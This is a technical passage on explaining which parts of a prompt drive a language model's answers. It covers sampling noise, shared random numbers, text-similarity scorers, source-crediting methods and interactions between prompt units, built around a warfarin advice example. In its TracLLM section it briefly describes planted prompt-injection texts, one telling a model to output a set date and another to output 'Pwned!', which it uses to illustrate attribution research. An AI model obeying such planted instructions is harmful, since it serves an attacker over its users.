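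The experiments in llmSHAP do not settle how large the noise is in practice. Naudot and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini lists of symptoms and asked for the likely disease, using a low temperature of 0.2. They treated Shapley values from fresh runs as the gold standard and found that cached values stayed consistently close to them. But another round of runs would give different reference values, so the comparison shows only that the cached values agree with one noisy set of scores.

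### Comparing whole sets of answers

An average can stay the same while the answers change, for instance when a model moves from uniformly cautious advice to a mixture of "yes" and "no". Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore compare whole sets of answers. Their method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis (DBSA), has five steps:

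1. Choose a token and find its nearest neighbours, the tokens whose embeddings are most similar.
2. Replace the token with one of these neighbours.
3. Sample many answers to the original prompt and many to the altered one.
4. Turn each answer into an embedding, and compare answers both within each set and between the two sets.
5. Calculate the size of the difference and a p-value, then average the results over the neighbours.

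Rauba and colleagues measure the difference with the energy distance. It is twice the average distance between answers from different sets, minus the average distance within each set. Suppose that two answers have distance 0 if they give the same advice and 1 if they give opposite advice. The original prompt leads to "No" in 80% of runs and "Yes" in 20%, and the altered prompt leads to "No" in 40% and "Yes" in 60%. Then

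$$E = 2(0.56) - 0.32 - 0.48 = 0.32$$

If the edit had no effect, two individual answers would still disagree 32% of the time, but the average distance between the sets would be 0.32, the same as within them, so the energy distance would be zero. DBSA therefore distinguishes ordinary variation from a change in the model's behaviour, and it requires only the model's output text and a way to embed it.

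The size of an edit's effect is more informative than its p-value, whether a test uses few samples or very many. In a clinical example, Rauba and colleagues found that none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect and concluded that the model was stable. But a test with few samples can easily miss a real effect. With very many samples, almost any edit becomes significant, because two different prompts rarely produce exactly the same probabilities.

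Noise may also affect Rauba and colleagues' comparison of seven models. Correlations between the models' rankings of the words in a prompt ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, which they interpret as evidence that different models are sensitive to different words, but unreliable scores would also produce low correlations. They found that the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuated with few samples and stabilized with more. Scoring the words a second time with the same model would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

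DBSA also measures something different from occlusion. As with the earlier swap of "warfarin" for "aspirin", a low score may show only that a similar drug leads to the same advice. If the advice did change, the test could not show whether the model responded to the new word's meaning or only its form.

### Reusing the same random numbers

Another way to reduce noise is to give both prompts the same luck. A sampler can choose a token by adding a random number to the log probability of every token and taking the highest total:

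$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i\,(\log p_i + g_i)$$

If the numbers $g_i$ are drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which has a lopsided bell shape, each token is chosen with probability exactly $p_i$. The analyst can store these numbers and reuse them after editing the prompt.

Suppose that the stored numbers for the first word are 0.3 for "No", 0.2 for "It" and 0.9 for "Yes".

| Prompt | Probabilities of "No", "It", "Yes" | Totals | Chosen word |
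|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80, 0.12, 0.03 | 0.08, −1.92, −2.61 | No |
| Without "for a sore knee" | 0.78, 0.14, 0.03 | 0.05, −1.77, −2.61 | No |
| Without "and takes warfarin" | 0.40, 0.20, 0.35 | −0.62, −1.41, −0.15 | Yes |

A small change in the probabilities usually doesn't change the chosen word, but a large one can. Suppose "No" competes with a single alternative and its probability falls from 0.80 to 0.78. A run before the drop and a separate run after it disagree about 33% of the time. If both runs use the same random numbers, they disagree only 2% of the time, which equals the drop in probability.

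Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, express the gain in terms of variance. If $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of two answers, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{separate}}(R-R') = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R-R') + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(R,R')$$

Sharing the random numbers helps whenever it makes the two scores rise and fall together. In the example with "No", separating the change of 0.02 from zero by two standard errors takes about 3,316 pairs of separate runs but only 196 pairs with shared numbers. An analyst who can see the probabilities could read the change for a single word directly. This shortcut doesn't exist for whole answers, and sharing the random numbers helps less with them because the texts may diverge.

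Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured the saving in samples when comparing different models on the same prompt. Comparing two small Llama models on computer-science questions took 40% fewer samples, and comparing very similar models took up to 75% fewer. There was almost no saving for models that differed greatly. If the largest saving also applied to edited prompts, the 3,232 answers in the earlier calculation would fall to 808. The saving is likely to be smaller for words whose removal changes the answer more, but larger effects need fewer runs anyway.

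Fixing the sampler's random seed does not guarantee that each position in the answer gets the same random numbers when the answer is generated again. Chatzi and colleagues note that a change in the number of input tokens can shift which numbers each position gets, so they store the state of the random number generator for every position. They tested this on 2,000 questions by changing one token in an answer and having two models regenerate the text after it. The new text was closer to the original when the models reused the stored states than when they used new random numbers.

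Alignment also fails when an answer gains or loses a word. If one answer begins "No. Ibuprofen" and the other "No, she shouldn't. Ibuprofen", the later words are sampled with different random numbers. *Waste Not, Want Not* (de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore, 2025) offers a partial fix. After each step, the method draws a new number only for the chosen token and rescales the numbers for all other tokens so that they remain valid for the next step. A token that was nearly chosen at one position therefore has a good chance of being chosen at the next.

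The method was tested on 300 questions and paraphrases of them. In some cases, it made pairs of answers more than 10% more similar when combined with averaging the model's probabilities over several paraphrases. That averaging changes the model's behaviour, so it would be unsuitable for explaining the original model. Without the averaging, the method leaves the probability of each answer unchanged. Getting the same consistency by lowering the temperature required roughly halving it.

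To use shared random numbers, the analyst needs control over the sampler or access to the probabilities for each token. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes how to draw numbers that could have produced an existing answer if nobody stored the original ones. At each position, the algorithm draws a total for every token, with the highest total for the token that appeared. It then subtracts each token's log probability from its total to get the random number.

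Ravfogel and colleagues used these numbers to study edits to a model rather than to a prompt. In one test, they edited the model to place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated sentences about unrelated subjects. The new sentences still differed from the originals by roughly 10% to 15%, the smallest change among the techniques they compared. They attribute this difference to small changes in token choice that quickly accumulate. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies recovered numbers after a change to the prompt and lets the user adjust how closely the new text resembles the original. This control is useful for writing variations on a student's essay, but in an attribution, the analyst's setting would partly determine how much the answer appears to change.

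Shared random numbers also cannot establish what the model "would have" written in a particular run. Another valid sampler divides the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens in order, draws one number, and picks the token whose share contains it. With a draw of 0.5, the original prompt gives "No", which occupies the range up to 0.80. Without the warfarin clause, "No" ends at 0.40 and "It" runs from 0.40 to 0.60, so the new answer begins with "It". The Gumbel sampler gave "Yes" for the same edit. Both samplers match the model's probabilities exactly, and as Ravfogel and colleagues point out, those probabilities alone cannot determine which counterfactual is correct.

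The choice of sampler matters for a claim about a single answer, but not for an average over many runs. Shared random numbers are therefore a sound way to estimate how much a removal changes the answers overall. For single answers, *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that conditioning the Gumbel numbers on an observed token always makes that token more likely to appear again. The claim that the chatbot would still have said "No" to this grandmother therefore depends partly on the model and partly on an assumption about how its sampler works.

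## Reducing the difference between two texts to one number

Running a prompt many times only helps an analyst who can put a number on each new answer, because LIME and Shapley values work by subtracting and averaging scores. A text-based scalarizer $S$ supplies that number by comparing the model's new answer $f(x)$ to an altered prompt $x$ with the original answer $y$:

$$v(x) = S\big(f(x);\, y\big)$$

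The attribution method then uses only $v$, so the explanation cannot show a difference that $S$ does not capture. Some scalarizers score each new answer on its own, without comparing it to another. Naudot and colleagues mention scoring sentiment, which in the warfarin case would explain how positive the chatbot sounds rather than what it advises.

### What each measure counts as a change

Three altered answers show how the measures differ.

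| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | "No. Ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding." |
| Paraphrase | "She shouldn't. Taking both drugs makes bleeding more likely." |
| Negation | "Yes. Ibuprofen with warfarin does not raise the risk of bleeding." |
| New reason | "No. Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys at her age." |

Only the negation changes the advice, and the resulting advice is medically wrong. The version with a new reason keeps the advice but changes the reason given for it, and the paraphrase changes neither.

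Embedding similarity is the cheapest measure. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, $u$ and $w$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,w) = \frac{u \cdot w}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

Texts on the same subject usually get similar embeddings, so changing the subject lowers the similarity score a lot, while adding "not" lowers it very little. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and a negated version. With one model, the paraphrase scored 0.82 and the negation 0.94. The negation scored higher with eight of the nine models shown, and the two scores were equal with the ninth.

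That headline is an unfavourable example. When Cao used sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer to the original than the negation was in 77% of cases. For looser paraphrases, the negation was closer about half the time. Long texts make the problem worse because one word is a smaller part of the whole. In a long sentence about research grants from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" lowers the similarity to 0.96, while the negated version scores 0.98. For question answering, *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) also found high similarity between a reference answer and its negation.

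Researchers have proposed ways to make embeddings better at detecting negation. Cao gives more weight to the parts of the embedding that best separate paraphrases from negations, and recommends doing so only for tasks in which negation matters. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) retrains embedding models on examples of negation and hedging, which would also help to separate "raises the risk" from "may raise the risk". With either method, comparing two texts still produces a single number that combines differences in subject, verdict and reason.

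BERTScore compares texts token by token. A language model gives each token an embedding that depends on its context, and each token is paired with the most similar token in the other text. For the original answer $y$ and the new answer $y'$,

$$R = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y}\max_{s \in y'}\cos(t,s), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y'|}\sum_{s \in y'}\max_{t \in y}\cos(t,s), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

BERTScore can also miss a negation. If ten tokens in a new answer each have a best match of 0.98 and an added "not" has a best match of 0.60, $P$ is still 0.945. A paraphrase with an average match of 0.80 would be scored as a much bigger change, even though it keeps the meaning.

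BARTScore uses the same formula as the log-probability score, but the probabilities come from a second language model, which takes the new answer as input instead of the prompt. The score is high if this model assigns a high probability to the original answer. It can therefore stay high when the new answer repeats the original and then adds "but a few tablets are fine", because the second model can copy the first part.

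Entailment log-odds come from a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. If $p_1$ is the probability that the new answer follows from the original and $p_2$ the probability of the reverse, Monteiro Paes and colleagues combine them as

$$p = \sqrt{p_1 p_2}, \qquad S = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Using both directions matters when an answer gets shorter. "No." follows from the original answer, so $p_1$ might be 0.95, but the warning about bleeding doesn't follow from "No.", so $p_2$ might be 0.05. The combined probability is then 0.22. This measure should handle the negation well, but it can give a low score to the answer with the new reason, because neither reason follows from the other.

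The Wasserstein distance measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, apply it to words. Each text is a bag of words with equal shares of weight, and the distance is the least total movement in an embedding space that turns one bag into the other:

$$W = \min_{T}\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, d(w_i, w'_j)$$

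Here $T_{ij}$ is the weight moved from word $w_i$ to word $w'_j$, and $d$ is the distance between their embeddings. A bag of words has no order, so "Take paracetamol, not ibuprofen" and "Take ibuprofen, not paracetamol" have a distance of zero.

gSMILE uses this distance as the score in its version of LIME. In theory, it compares the probability distributions over all possible answers. In practice, it compares embeddings of generated texts, so the distance also includes ordinary variation between runs. The energy distance that Rauba and colleagues use separates the two by comparing many answers to each prompt.

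Dehghani and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance partly because the linear model fitted it well. With GPT-3.5 and 30 altered prompts, the model explained 71% of the variance when they used this distance for both prompts and answers, compared with 32% for cosine similarity. A good fit shows that a linear model can predict the distance, but the distance may still not reflect meaning. The 71% also fell to 34% with 64 altered prompts and was 43% with 256, so the small sample probably inflated it.

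A language-model judge is the most flexible option, because the analyst can specify which differences count. For example, the analyst can tell the judge to return 1 if both texts give the same advice and 0 otherwise, so that a paraphrase or a new reason for the advice should not affect the score. However, the score may still change with wording that the judge was told to ignore.

In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) report that a judge rating answer quality gave different scores to two answers with the same content. Both answers said that Connie May Fowler was a memoirist and cited the same two books, but the judge gave one 0.3 and the other 1.0 in all ten runs. The model had written the higher-scoring answer after receiving one extra, irrelevant source. For that combination of sources, a Shapley calculation would credit the irrelevant source with 0.7. Testing the judge on paraphrases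 of the same answer would reveal the error, but rerunning it on the same text would not.

### How the measure reorders the prompt

Suppose that three phrases are deleted from the warfarin prompt, one at a time, and each deletion produces one of the altered answers. The table gives each phrase's attribution, which is one minus the similarity between the new answer and the original. The scores are invented, and the entailment column uses the probability $p$ rather than its log-odds.

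| Deleted phrase | New answer | Embedding similarity | Entailment | Judge of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "for a sore knee" | Paraphrase | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| "is 82 and" | Negation | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1 |
| "and takes warfarin" | New reason | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |

With embeddings, the grandmother's age looks least important, although removing it reverses the advice. With entailment, age ranks first and warfarin is close behind. With the judge, only age appears important. The chatbot, the deletions and the answers are the same in every column, so the results differ only because of how the answers are compared.

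The judge's column suits an analyst who only wants to know whether the chatbot would still say no. It can't show where the warning about bleeding came from, because the judge is told to ignore the reason given for the answer. Embedding similarity is unsuitable for either purpose, though it would be a reasonable way to find which words set the subject of the answer.

The scale of a measure can also change which phrase appears more important. Suppose that restoring one phrase to a shortened prompt raises the entailment probability from 0.50 to 0.90, and restoring another to a different shortened prompt raises it from 0.90 to 0.99. The first phrase adds more probability (0.40 versus 0.09), but the second adds more on the log-odds scale (2.40 versus 2.20). Occlusion avoids this reversal because it always compares with the same full prompt. LIME and Shapley values combine changes from many starting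 points, so switching from probabilities to log-odds can change their rankings.

### MExGen's comparison of scalarizers

The most systematic comparison comes from MExGen, a framework that Monteiro Paes and colleagues presented at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It explains summaries and answers that a model bases on a supplied text:

1. Split the text into sentences and delete some of them.
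2. Have the model answer again from what remains, and score the new answer with a scalarizer. The log-probability version scores the original answer instead.
3. Compute attributions with occlusion or with versions of LIME and Shapley values that delete only a few units at a time.
4. Split the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, and repeat.

A diagram of the method happens to show how a scalarizer can exaggerate a change. Asked where Beyoncé was born, a model answers, "She was born and raised in Houston." Removing "and raised" from the source text changes the answer to "She was born in Houston" and lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.4, even though both answers name the same city.

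Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared six scalarizers by computing attributions with each and checking how similarly they ranked the parts of the text. DistilBART, a small summarisation model, wrote one-sentence summaries of 1,000 news articles. Flan-T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, answered 1,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. The table gives the rank correlation between each scalarizer's attributions and those from the log-probability score, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

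| Scalarizer | News summaries | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Entailment log-odds | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Log-odds from a summarisation model | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| BARTScore | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The correlations in the summaries column come from the LIME variant, and those in the answers column come from the Shapley variant. Using the LIME variant for the short answers lowered the correlations to between 0.37 and 0.39. The five text-based measures correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.68 to 0.95 on the summaries. The highest correlation was between BARTScore and the summarisation model's log-odds, which is unsurprising because both used the same model and nearly the same formula.

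The log-probability score keeps the original answer fixed, while the other five score a newly generated one, so the gap in correlations reflects this difference as well as how the texts are compared. The new answers also came from greedy decoding, which can hide gradual changes in probability.

Weak rank correlations can also exaggerate the disagreement about the most important words, because rank correlation counts every unit equally, whereas a few large scores dominate cosine similarity. For the short answers explained with the LIME variant, the cosine similarity between the lists of attribution scores was 0.82 to 0.86, so the measures probably agreed on the most important words and ordered the unimportant ones differently. For the news summaries, the cosine similarity was only 0.58 to 0.72, so the measures probably disagreed on some high-scoring phrases too.

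Monteiro Paes and colleagues then deleted the highest-ranked parts of each article and measured the change in the summary with three of the scalarizers. Explanations generally did best when tested with the scalarizer that had produced them. A method that selects words whose removal lowers BERTScore will do well when BERTScore is also the test, so this kind of test cannot establish which scalarizer is right.

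Explanations from the log-probability score also did well when tested with other measures, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend that score when probabilities are available. Among the measures that require only text, BERTScore came closest to it, and embedding similarity was about as close. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses MExGen with the probability-based scalarizer to explain short answers from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This scalarizer is a sensible choice for short answers, but the objections to scoring one exact wording still apply.

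### What 88 practitioners preferred

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also surveyed machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company and kept 88 valid responses. Each participant read a news article and DistilBART's summary of it, then compared versions of the article in which colours showed the attribution scores.

When asked which version better explained how the model had generated the summary, participants chose BERTScore in 57% of comparisons (95% confidence interval: 50% to 65%) and the log-probability score in 35%. They considered the two identical in the rest. Participants also preferred BERTScore by 64% to 31%.

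This result concerns plausibility. The participants saw an article, a summary and coloured highlights, but not what DistilBART wrote when a phrase was missing. They could judge whether the highlights matched their own idea of how someone would summarise the article, but could not check whether the model had used those phrases. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the study measures perception and not necessarily fidelity.

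The participants' other choices support this reading. They considered the LIME variant more faithful than the Shapley variant, although the two had performed very similarly in the automated tests. The highlights appealed to people for some reason that the tests did not measure. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that access to text alone may sometimes be as good as access to probabilities, but a preference for one set of highlights is weak evidence for that.

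### When an answer makes several claims

All of these comparisons used a single sentence or a short phrase. A chatbot's answer is often longer: "No. Ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, and her kidneys are more vulnerable at her age. See a doctor if the knee swells." This answer makes four claims, and each may depend on a different part of the prompt.

Suppose an analyst runs each prompt many times and records the share of answers that include each claim. The table, again with invented numbers, shows how far that share falls after each deletion.

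| Claim | "is 82" | "takes warfarin" | "for a sore knee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She should not take ibuprofen | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| The combination raises the risk of bleeding | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Her kidneys are more vulnerable | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| See a doctor if the knee swells | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The separate rows show that the advice against ibuprofen depends mainly on the warfarin, the remark about kidneys on her age, and the last sentence on the knee. The averages hide these differences and make all three phrases look equally important. A better similarity measure could not recover the differences from one number, because that number combines all the claims.

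Scoring one claim at a time also restores much of what makes classifiers easy to explain. The question "Does the answer advise against ibuprofen?" means the same thing for every new answer, however the chatbot phrases it. The analyst can reuse the same generated answers for every claim, so only the amount of scoring grows. With four claims, the 3,232 answers in the earlier calculation would require 12,928 yes-or-no judgements.

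MaxShapley divides answers in this way to credit the sources behind AI search results. Patel and colleagues designed it as a possible basis for paying the publishers of those sources. A language model splits the answer into key points, each of which may be supported by different pages. If a user asks which government post was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*, one key point is that Shirley Temple played the part and another is that she became Chief of Protocol of the United States.

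The language model then scores how well each source supports each key point, from 0 to 1. The value of a set of sources $I$ is

$$U(I) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in I} v_{ij}$$

where $v_{ij}$ is source $i$'s support for key point $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that point. Only the best available source counts for each point, and this makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. Suppose that a drug leaflet supports the claim about bleeding with a score of 1.0, a health blog with 0.7 and a page about knees with 0. The leaflet and the blog share the first 0.7 equally, and the leaflet keeps the remaining 0.3. Their values are 0.65 and 0.35, and the page about knees gets nothing.

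MaxShapley never reruns the search model with a source removed, so its scores measure how well each source supports the answer, not how much it influenced the answer. The chatbot might give the same warning about warfarin and ibuprofen without the leaflet, because its training data covered the subject, but the leaflet would still get most of the credit. Such scores may be acceptable for paying publishers, but they do not explain why the chatbot wrote the warning.

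The tests partly address this gap. On 100 questions with six sources each, the overlap between MaxShapley's top-ranked sources and those human annotators had marked as relevant was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens that a full Shapley calculation required. The annotators were judging relevance, so this result again concerns support. MaxShapley's rankings also correlated with Shapley values computed by running the search model on every subset of sources, strongly on two datasets and moderately on a third. This suggests that sources that support an answer often influence it too when the answer depends on the supplied pages, although those Shapley values relied on a judge with the same sensitivity to wording as in the memoirist example.

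The result also depends on how the language model divides the answer. MaxShapley normally filters out redundant key points. In a test on 30 questions from each dataset, skipping this step raised agreement with annotators from 0.76 to 0.89 on one dataset and lowered it from 0.78 to 0.73 on another. Splitting "Ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding" into a claim about a drug interaction and a claim about bleeding could similarly double the weight of the warfarin clause in any average.

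A list of claims from the original answer also omits anything that appears only in the new answers. If the analyst deletes the warfarin clause, the chatbot may add "Check first whether she takes a blood thinner." This is an important effect of the deletion, but it matches no claim on the list. The analyst can find such additions by also extracting claims from the new answers, or by using a whole-text similarity score to flag answers that changed. A whole-text score is adequate for a one-line answer, or for finding which of 100 passages deserve a closer look. If an answer gives advice, the verdict should have its own score, because a "not" that reverses it may barely change the whole-text score.

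## Dividing credit among the parts of a prompt

Suppose the analyst scores one claim, such as the advice against ibuprofen, and runs each altered prompt often enough to average out the noise. The analyst then has to turn those scores into one number for each part of the prompt. Those numbers can still misdescribe the prompt, because they don't show which parts work together.

### Either fact is enough, or both are necessary

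In this example, "82" and "warfarin" are the only two units, and a version of the prompt scores 1 if the chatbot answers "No" and 0 otherwise. A cautious chatbot answers "No" if the prompt contains either unit, while a permissive one answers "No" only if the prompt contains both.

| Units kept | Cautious chatbot | Permissive chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| "82" | 1 | 0 |
| "warfarin" | 1 | 0 |
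| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Occlusion gives both units a score of 0 for the cautious chatbot, because removing either one leaves the "No" in place. Yet the two units together completely determine the answer. For the permissive chatbot, both units score 1, and the scores add up to twice the actual change.

The Shapley value of each unit is one half with both chatbots. With the cautious one, "82" adds 1 when "warfarin" is absent and 0 when it is present. With the permissive one, "82" adds 0 when "warfarin" is absent and 1 when it is present, so the average is the same. The values now add up correctly, but the user can't tell from them whether the advice would change if she left out her grandmother's age. A linear model that weights all four versions equally also gives each unit one half. The models fitted to the two chatbots differ only in their intercepts, and the cautious one's model predicts an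 impossible score of 1.25 for the full prompt.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both situations in longer prompts. To answer whether Alice is taller than Charlie, a model might need two texts, one stating that Alice is taller than Bob and another stating that Bob is taller than Charlie. In the other example, a web page gives the release date of a television series, and an attacker has planted an instruction to output the same date. Removing just one of these texts doesn't change the answer, so occlusion identifies neither.

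They also describe the reverse of occlusion, called single text contribution, which gives the model one text at a time and measures how probable the original answer is. It would find both texts about the release date but miss the two about height, since neither height text supports the answer by itself.

### Why the effects do not add up

A linear model assumes that a unit has the same effect whatever else the prompt contains. Ordinary writing often breaks this assumption. Suppose the user writes "She takes warfarin" and then corrects this with "She stopped it last year." The chatbot might answer "No" with a probability of 0.80 after the first sentence alone, 0.35 after both, and 0.30 after the second alone or neither. The correction lowers the probability by 0.45 when the first sentence is present but has no effect otherwise. An equally weighted linear fit assigns the correction an effect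 of −0.225, which is wrong in both cases.

The correction works like a negation and also depends on the earlier sentence for the meaning of "it". Instructions cause the same difficulty. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, one planted text states that Bob's favourite phrase is "Pwned!", a second tells the model to output Bob's favourite phrase, and neither has much effect without the other.

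There is also a reason in the design of the models. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, studied classifiers built on the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. An additive model gives every token a weight and sums the weights:

$$F(t) = b + \sum_i w(t_i)$$

In an additive model that gives "perfect" a weight of 1.5, each repetition of the word raises the output by 1.5. But a transformer's attention step takes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. The average of several identical vectors is the same vector, so repeating "perfect" changes nothing. Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer with any number of layers therefore cannot match an additive model, except in trivial cases.

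The proof leaves out the information about token positions that real transformers have. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of realistic size could not use that information to undo the averaging. They also trained unmodified versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial data in which the label depended on a sum of word weights. Repeating "perfect" more and more times in the input barely changed these models' outputs, whereas simple networks without attention learned the sum well.

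This theorem rules out exact agreement with the model over all possible inputs, but LIME only has to approximate the model on versions of one prompt with parts missing. The theorem doesn't establish how large the error is for a given prompt.

As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, which gives each token a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

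SLALOM gives each token a value, which is the output the token would produce alone, and an importance, which determines how much it counts beside other tokens. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but such low importance that other words easily outweighed it. When the researchers removed up to ten random tokens, SLALOM predicted the classifier's output with up to 70% less error than the closest competing method. When they removed the highest-ranked words first, SLALOM only tied with Shapley values on average.

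SLALOM can describe the cautious chatbot, because the average of two equal values is the same value. But a weighted average never exceeds its largest term, so SLALOM cannot describe the permissive chatbot, where two facts that do little separately have a large effect together.

### Scoring pairs of units

The direct remedy is to give pairs their own scores. For units $a$ and $b$, the interaction is

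$$I_{ab} = v(ab) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\emptyset)$$

The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the cautious chatbot and +1 for the permissive one. A negative interaction means that the units can replace each other, and a positive one means that they depend on each other.

A prompt with 100 units has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so testing every group is rarely practical. *SPEX* (2025) avoids testing them all by using a Fourier transform, which rewrites the score as a sum of simple patterns, one for each group of units. For both chatbots, each single unit has a coefficient of 1/4. The pair has a coefficient of −1/4 for the cautious chatbot and +1/4 for the permissive one.

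Each subset has its own coefficient, but an algorithm can find the large ones with little computation if nearly all the others are close to zero. Experiments in SPEX suggest that this condition holds for deep-learning models and that the large coefficients mostly belong to small groups. Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), which aims to find interactions with fewer runs of the model, describes SPEX as the first robust method of this kind to handle about 1,000 units. SPEX replaces removed words with a mask token, so its results depend on how the model responds to that token.

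*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested interactions in cases where the correct explanation was known. It covers decision models, a new type of language model that writes no text and returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers, so its results concern classification. Delaunay added artificial rules to a medical triage task, such as "classify the case as immediate if the note mentions the code word 'saffron'". Some rules required any one of two or three code words, and others required two together. The table shows the share of each method's top-ranked words that were code words, across six models and only in cases where the model had followed the rule.

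| Rule | Occlusion | LIME | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Any of three words | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Both of two words | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 |

Shapley values found the right words under every rule but could not distinguish "either" from "both". To distinguish them, Delaunay computed interactions among the five highest-ranked words, which takes 32 runs. This identified the correct pair and sign in 88% of cases with the "either" rule and in all cases with the "both" rule. Using log-odds instead of probabilities raised accuracy to 98% for "either" but lowered it to 91% for "both". Log-odds help when several words each push the probability close to 1, because further evidence then barely changes the probability. In one of Delaunay's illustrations, removing a word lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability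 only from 0.989 to 0.943.

If the analyst already has two candidate words, four runs are enough: one with only those two words, one with each word alone, and one with neither. These runs gave the correct sign in 98% to 100% of cases.

The interaction signs also helped some other models predict a decision model's behaviour. On ten notes that contained only one of two required code words, Gemma4-31B predicted none of the decisions correctly from ordinary Shapley values alone, but all ten when it also had the signs. A second model improved from one correct prediction to nine, but two others hardly improved.

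### Answers the model already knew

A part of the prompt can also repeat what the model learned in training, as when a drug leaflet contains a warning the chatbot would have given anyway. If the probability that the chatbot answers "No" is 0.80 with the leaflet and 0.78 without it, the leaflet scores 0.02.

The leaflet's score of 0.02 correctly measures how much it changed the answer. It doesn't show that the leaflet could not have produced the answer in a model that lacked the relevant knowledge. Shapley values don't solve this problem, because the analyst cannot remove what the model has learned. If the leaflet is the only unit under study, its Shapley value is also 0.02.

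In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee and colleagues ran into this problem when they had models write short biographies from a supplied list of facts. For each sentence of a biography, various methods selected the facts that seemed responsible for it. The model then wrote a new biography without those facts, and an entailment model scored from 0 to 1 how well the new text supported the original sentence. With Llama-3.1-8B, random selection left a score of 0.65, and the other methods that used only text still left scores of 0.42 to 0.54. Rezaee and colleagues suggest that the scores didn't fall further because the model could write plausible text from memory, even though it was told to use only the supplied facts.

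Memory is a plausible explanation, but the scoring method may account for part of the result. The score compares only support and contradiction and ignores the case where the new text does neither, so a biography that omits a fact does not necessarily score near zero.

A second measure scaled the log probability of the original sentence so that an empty prompt scores 0 and the full prompt scores 1. Removing the facts whose wording matched the sentence lowered the score to 0.20, so most of the prompt's contribution was lost. Testing biographies of invented people, whom the model could not have learned about, would distinguish between the two explanations.

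*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) treats low scores as informative. If the model relied on its training to produce a statement, a method that measures influence rather than support should give every part of the supplied text a low score. Occlusion, which removes one passage at a time, cannot establish that the model relied on its training, because two passages that repeat each other also score zero. Removing many passages at once is a better test, since some versions of the prompt will lack both copies. The simplest check is to compute the probability of the statement with no supplied text. If it stays high, the model did not need any of the passages.

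### Choosing the units

The results also depend on how the analyst divides the prompt. If "is 82 and takes warfarin" is a single unit, it scores 1 for both chatbots and the difference between them disappears. Dividing the prompt more finely can shift credit from one fact to another. Suppose that the analyst splits "takes warfarin" into two words and the cautious chatbot needs both to recognise the drug. It now answers "No" if the prompt contains "82" or both of the other words. The Shapley values are

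| Unit | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| "82" | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| "takes warfarin" | 1/2 | 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 |

The age now appears twice as important as the drug, though the chatbot has not changed.

Researchers choose units to suit their task. Rezaee and colleagues use sentences because a sentence is the smallest piece of text that expresses a complete thought. Wang and colleagues divide long documents into passages of 100 words. Delaunay uses whole words and found that using tokens instead barely changed the quality of the explanations.

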